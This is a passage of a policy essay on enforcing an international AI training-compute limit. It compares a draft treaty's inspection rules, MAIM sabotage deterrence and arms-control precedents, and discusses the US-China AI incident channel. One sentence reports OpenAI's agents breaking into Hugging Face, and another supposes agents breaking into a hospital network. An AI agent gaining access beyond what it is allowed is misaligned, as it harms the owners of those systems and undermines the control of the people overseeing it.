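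The deadlines are meant to be short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they use force. If a government waits five days for an explanation and the Council then immediately orders an inspection, inspectors could still take six days in total to get inside. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at a realistic speed would perform about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit. Requesting an inspection directly would reduce this to about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP if the Council decided immediately, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

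The Council's voting rule is a more serious problem. Every member must consent to a challenge inspection, so the United States and China, the first two members, could each apparently veto an inspection of their own territory, and perhaps also a finding that they had broken the treaty. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. The procedure might work well against a third country, but it is weakest against the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues describe as the centres of frontier AI development.

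American and Chinese inspectors would have continuing access to declared sites, and each country would use its own intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones. But if American intelligence found a suspicious building in China and China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to choose, without having seen inside, between negotiating, imposing sanctions and attacking.

The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If investigators had a list of 1,000 buildings that might contain a hidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. These inspections are therefore useful mainly for confirming a specific suspicion.

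The draft handles the initial registration of chips more cleverly, by giving the largest clusters the least time. In the proposed schedule, governments register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. At full rated speed, a cluster of 1,000 needs almost twelve days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so its deadline falls just before it could reach that total. Governments could likewise give small sites more notice of inspections than large ones.

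A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters under supervision. This would give other countries time to respond if the departing country cooperated. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the training compute limit in about seven hours.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in 2025, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain lasting dominance through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run, or damage the data centre itself. States that expect such sabotage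 have little reason to try.

MAIM needs neither a treaty nor a compute limit. The proposal recommends that states announce an escalation ladder (the order in which they would move from mild sabotage to severe), be more open about their data centres, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Scher and colleagues' treaty does not require data centres to be far from cities, partly because many already stand near them and partly because Scher and colleagues think attackers could probably shut a data centre down with little other damage.

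| | Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | announced: training above 10^24 FLOP, among other things | any project that a rival considers a threat to its survival |
| Access to sites | resident inspectors, and challenge inspections at 24 hours' notice | voluntary openness about data centres |
| Possible responses | announced, from questions to military force | announced, if states publish a ladder |
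| Time and method of an attack | may be secret until afterwards | secret |

Both approaches keep the method of attack secret because a rival that knew how a government planned to break into its network could fix the weakness.

MAIM has drawn much criticism. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts that it is comparable to nuclear deterrence. One difference is that everybody recognises a nuclear explosion, whereas a rival must guess how much compute a foreign training run has used and what the model will be able to do, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had become intolerable.

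*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, because the threat will not deter a leader who has never heard it or does not take it seriously. The paper also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project requires. A rival might then have to watch thousands of small sites instead of a few large ones.

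Another objection to MAIM is that sabotage could lead to war, possibly nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that an unrestrained race also raises this risk, so the objection alone does not show that MAIM is worse than no deterrence.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue, in reply to critics, that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They say capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to stabilise the threats than to ignore them. This is a reasonable answer to people who think MAIM would introduce the danger of sabotage, but it is less convincing against Wildeford's doubt, since states may be tempted to threaten sabotage even if the threats deter no one.

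Sabotage would also have to be very reliable to deter a state. If a state valued a successful training run at 100 times its cost and faced no further penalty for failing, the deterrence formula for developers implies that it would still try unless sabotage had about a 99 per cent chance of stopping the run. If stopped, it might try again a few months later.

Another weakness of secret sabotage is that the target may not recognise it. Large training runs fail often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3.1 model, about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware. A government whose run had been sabotaged might blame a faulty chip and learn nothing about its rival's resolve. A government might also blame a rival for an accidental fault.

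A compute limit could make MAIM somewhat safer by giving both sides the same threshold. A threat to act against any training run above 10^27 FLOP is clearer than a threat to act against dangers to a state's survival. But the state making the threat would still have to measure its rival's run, and without inspectors it would probably have only a rough estimate.

### How much notice arms inspectors give

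Arms control treaties have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The suspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive at its border. It can then negotiate over the area they may enter, but must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and check most vehicles that leave.

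The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quicker access in countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, an agreement that extends its right to look for undeclared nuclear work. The agency normally gives these countries 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, and sometimes less.

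The table shows how much training 10,000 H100s could do before the inspectors got inside.

| Procedure | Time before entry | Training compute in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, during a visit to the same site | about 2 hours | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| IAEA, other visits under the Additional Protocol | 24 hours | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | 24 hours after the Council's decision | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
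| Chemical Weapons Convention | up to 5 days with the minimum notice | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The five days in the last row would be too long under a limit of 10^24 FLOP but would hardly matter under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Even a site with a million H100s would use less than a fifth of the higher limit in five days.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has a better voting rule. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, so a suspected country cannot block one alone. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus instead, presumably because the United States and China might refuse to accept the convention's rule for their own data centres.

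A compute treaty should not copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's secrecy rules unchanged. Under "managed access", the host may protect sensitive information by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Inspectors can still take chemical samples when these precautions are in place, but in a data centre, logging off the computers could hide the evidence inspectors need.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

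No country appears to have ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain blamed Russia and asked the convention's inspectors to confirm which substance had been used, but did not ask them to search a Russian laboratory.

Governments have several plausible reasons to avoid requesting these inspections. A request is a public accusation, and the accused country may respond with one of its own. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. A guilty country with several days to clean up may also pass the inspection and cite the result as proof of innocence. Quiet diplomacy carries fewer of these risks.

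The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some countries from hiding weapons, so that nobody needed to request one. The lack of requests fits either explanation. But the Salisbury attack, and chemical attacks in Syria after it joined the convention in 2013, make it unlikely that deterrence is the full explanation.

The IAEA's experience is more encouraging. It uses its access under the Additional Protocol more than a hundred times in a typical year, often to check routine declarations, so a visit does not imply that anybody has accused the host of cheating. A compute treaty could do something similar by requiring each major power to accept a fixed number of short-notice inspections every year, at sites chosen by the other side or by lottery. If China had to accept 20 such visits a year, an American request to see a particular building would attract much less attention.

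Routine access can still fail when a government is determined to refuse. In 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding evidence of undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused and announced within weeks that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal strengthened the suspicion but didn't stop the nuclear programme. Under a low compute limit, a country that refused entry for a few weeks could finish training a forbidden model in that time.

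### Evidence against escalation

A longer notice period gives the suspected government time to explain itself, reassure its armed forces and confirm that the visitors are really inspectors, but it also gives a guilty government more time to hide evidence. The right length depends partly on how long the evidence lasts.

Nuclear material is hard to remove completely. In 2003 Iran delayed IAEA sampling for months at a workshop called Kalaye Electric and renovated the building, but inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. A deleted training log may leave no comparable trace.

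Searches at the gate would not stop anyone from sending the model out over a network, so a treaty should also require the host to disconnect the site from outside networks as soon as it receives notice and let foreign officials check the cables.

Tamper-proof records on the chips, like those Shavit proposed, could serve the same purpose as the uranium particles, and missing records would themselves be suspicious. The records would not help at a hidden site that uses older chips.

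The balance is different for sabotage, because the risk of war is much higher. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign site is training a forbidden model. It estimates that unannounced sabotage has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, and that a warning beforehand would reduce this to 1 per cent. A warning would also give a guilty government a 40 per cent chance of saving the model. If W is the harm from a war and D is the expected harm from the model, the two choices have these expected costs:

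sabotage without warning: 0.05W

sabotage after a warning: 0.01W + (0.3 × 0.4)D = 0.01W + 0.12D

Sabotage without warning is the better option only if W is less than 3D. If the government is 90 per cent sure about the site, the threshold rises to 9D. If officials can cut the site's network and so reduce the chance of saving the model from 40 to 5 per cent, the threshold falls below 0.4D.

| Chance that the site is guilty | Chance that a warning lets the model escape | Sabotage without warning is better if |
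|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | W is less than 3D |
| 90% | 40% | W is less than 9D |
| 30% | 5% | W is less than 0.4D |

All of these probabilities are invented, and a real government would struggle to estimate any of them. The calculation also leaves out the option of doing nothing. It still shows where supporters of a limit are likely to disagree. Someone who believes that a particular model could end human life will put D far above W. But a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would still use less compute than DeepSeek-R1 did, and someone who notices this will expect very little harm from the run and will not risk a war to stop it.

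As with domestic stop orders, a low compute limit leaves the least time for a warning, and the danger is also hardest to show. This is a strong reason to rely on inspections and trade restrictions to enforce a low limit, and to reserve sabotage for cases where the evidence of danger goes well beyond the FLOP count.

Inspections carry less risk of war because inspectors arrive openly and their hosts can see what they are doing. Even a surprise inspection between states gives the host a little notice, since foreign inspectors have to cross a border and be let in. A government choosing between 2 and 24 hours' notice should usually give more weight to preserving evidence than to the small difference in the risk of escalation.

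### An unspecified response

Governments could detect a breach and still have no agreed way to respond. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis of enforcement at detection. They do not specify what should trigger a response, what the response should be or what would make it deter violations. They also leave open who should run the system and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

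Scher and colleagues answer more of these questions but leave the most dangerous decision to each government's judgement. Their draft does not define how strong "credible evidence" must be, so a power-meter alarm, an informant and a satellite image might each satisfy one government but not another.

States could narrow this gap by agreeing on some responses beforehand. For example, if a country refused inspectors entry for more than 24 hours, the others could automatically stop selling it AI chips until it let them in. The country would know beforehand what would happen if it refused, and nobody would mistake a cancelled shipment for a military attack. This would put pressure on a country that imports its chips, but it would do much less to stop a training run on chips the country already had, or to influence a country that could make its own.

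Scher and colleagues mention that, more drastically, American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters. A switch could stop a run without bombing the cluster, but each country would have to trust its rival not to use it during an unrelated dispute. They leave this out of the main agreement, which relies on milder ways to discourage withdrawal.

### The US-China dialogue

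The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks but have announced nothing close to a compute limit. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments. At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, but Beijing still uses the term "artificial intelligence."

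The September announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was already under way and that the two countries were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

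Incidents like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face show why an AI incident channel between the US and China could be useful. If American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might suspect the US government, and a prompt call could prevent a mistaken response. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that such unauthorised access would be a likely reason to notify the other side.

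Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing those reports with each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm. A training run that exceeded a compute limit might not meet that description, because it might not have harmed anyone yet.

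Still, the channel could eventually carry advance notice of training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and some information sharing. In the second stage, the United States and China would set up secure communication channels and notify each other before training runs above an agreed threshold. A government that had received such a notice would be less likely to mistake a declared run for a secret project. It could also ask the other government about any undeclared run it detected.

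Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship can currently support. He notes that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid commitments that would slow it down.
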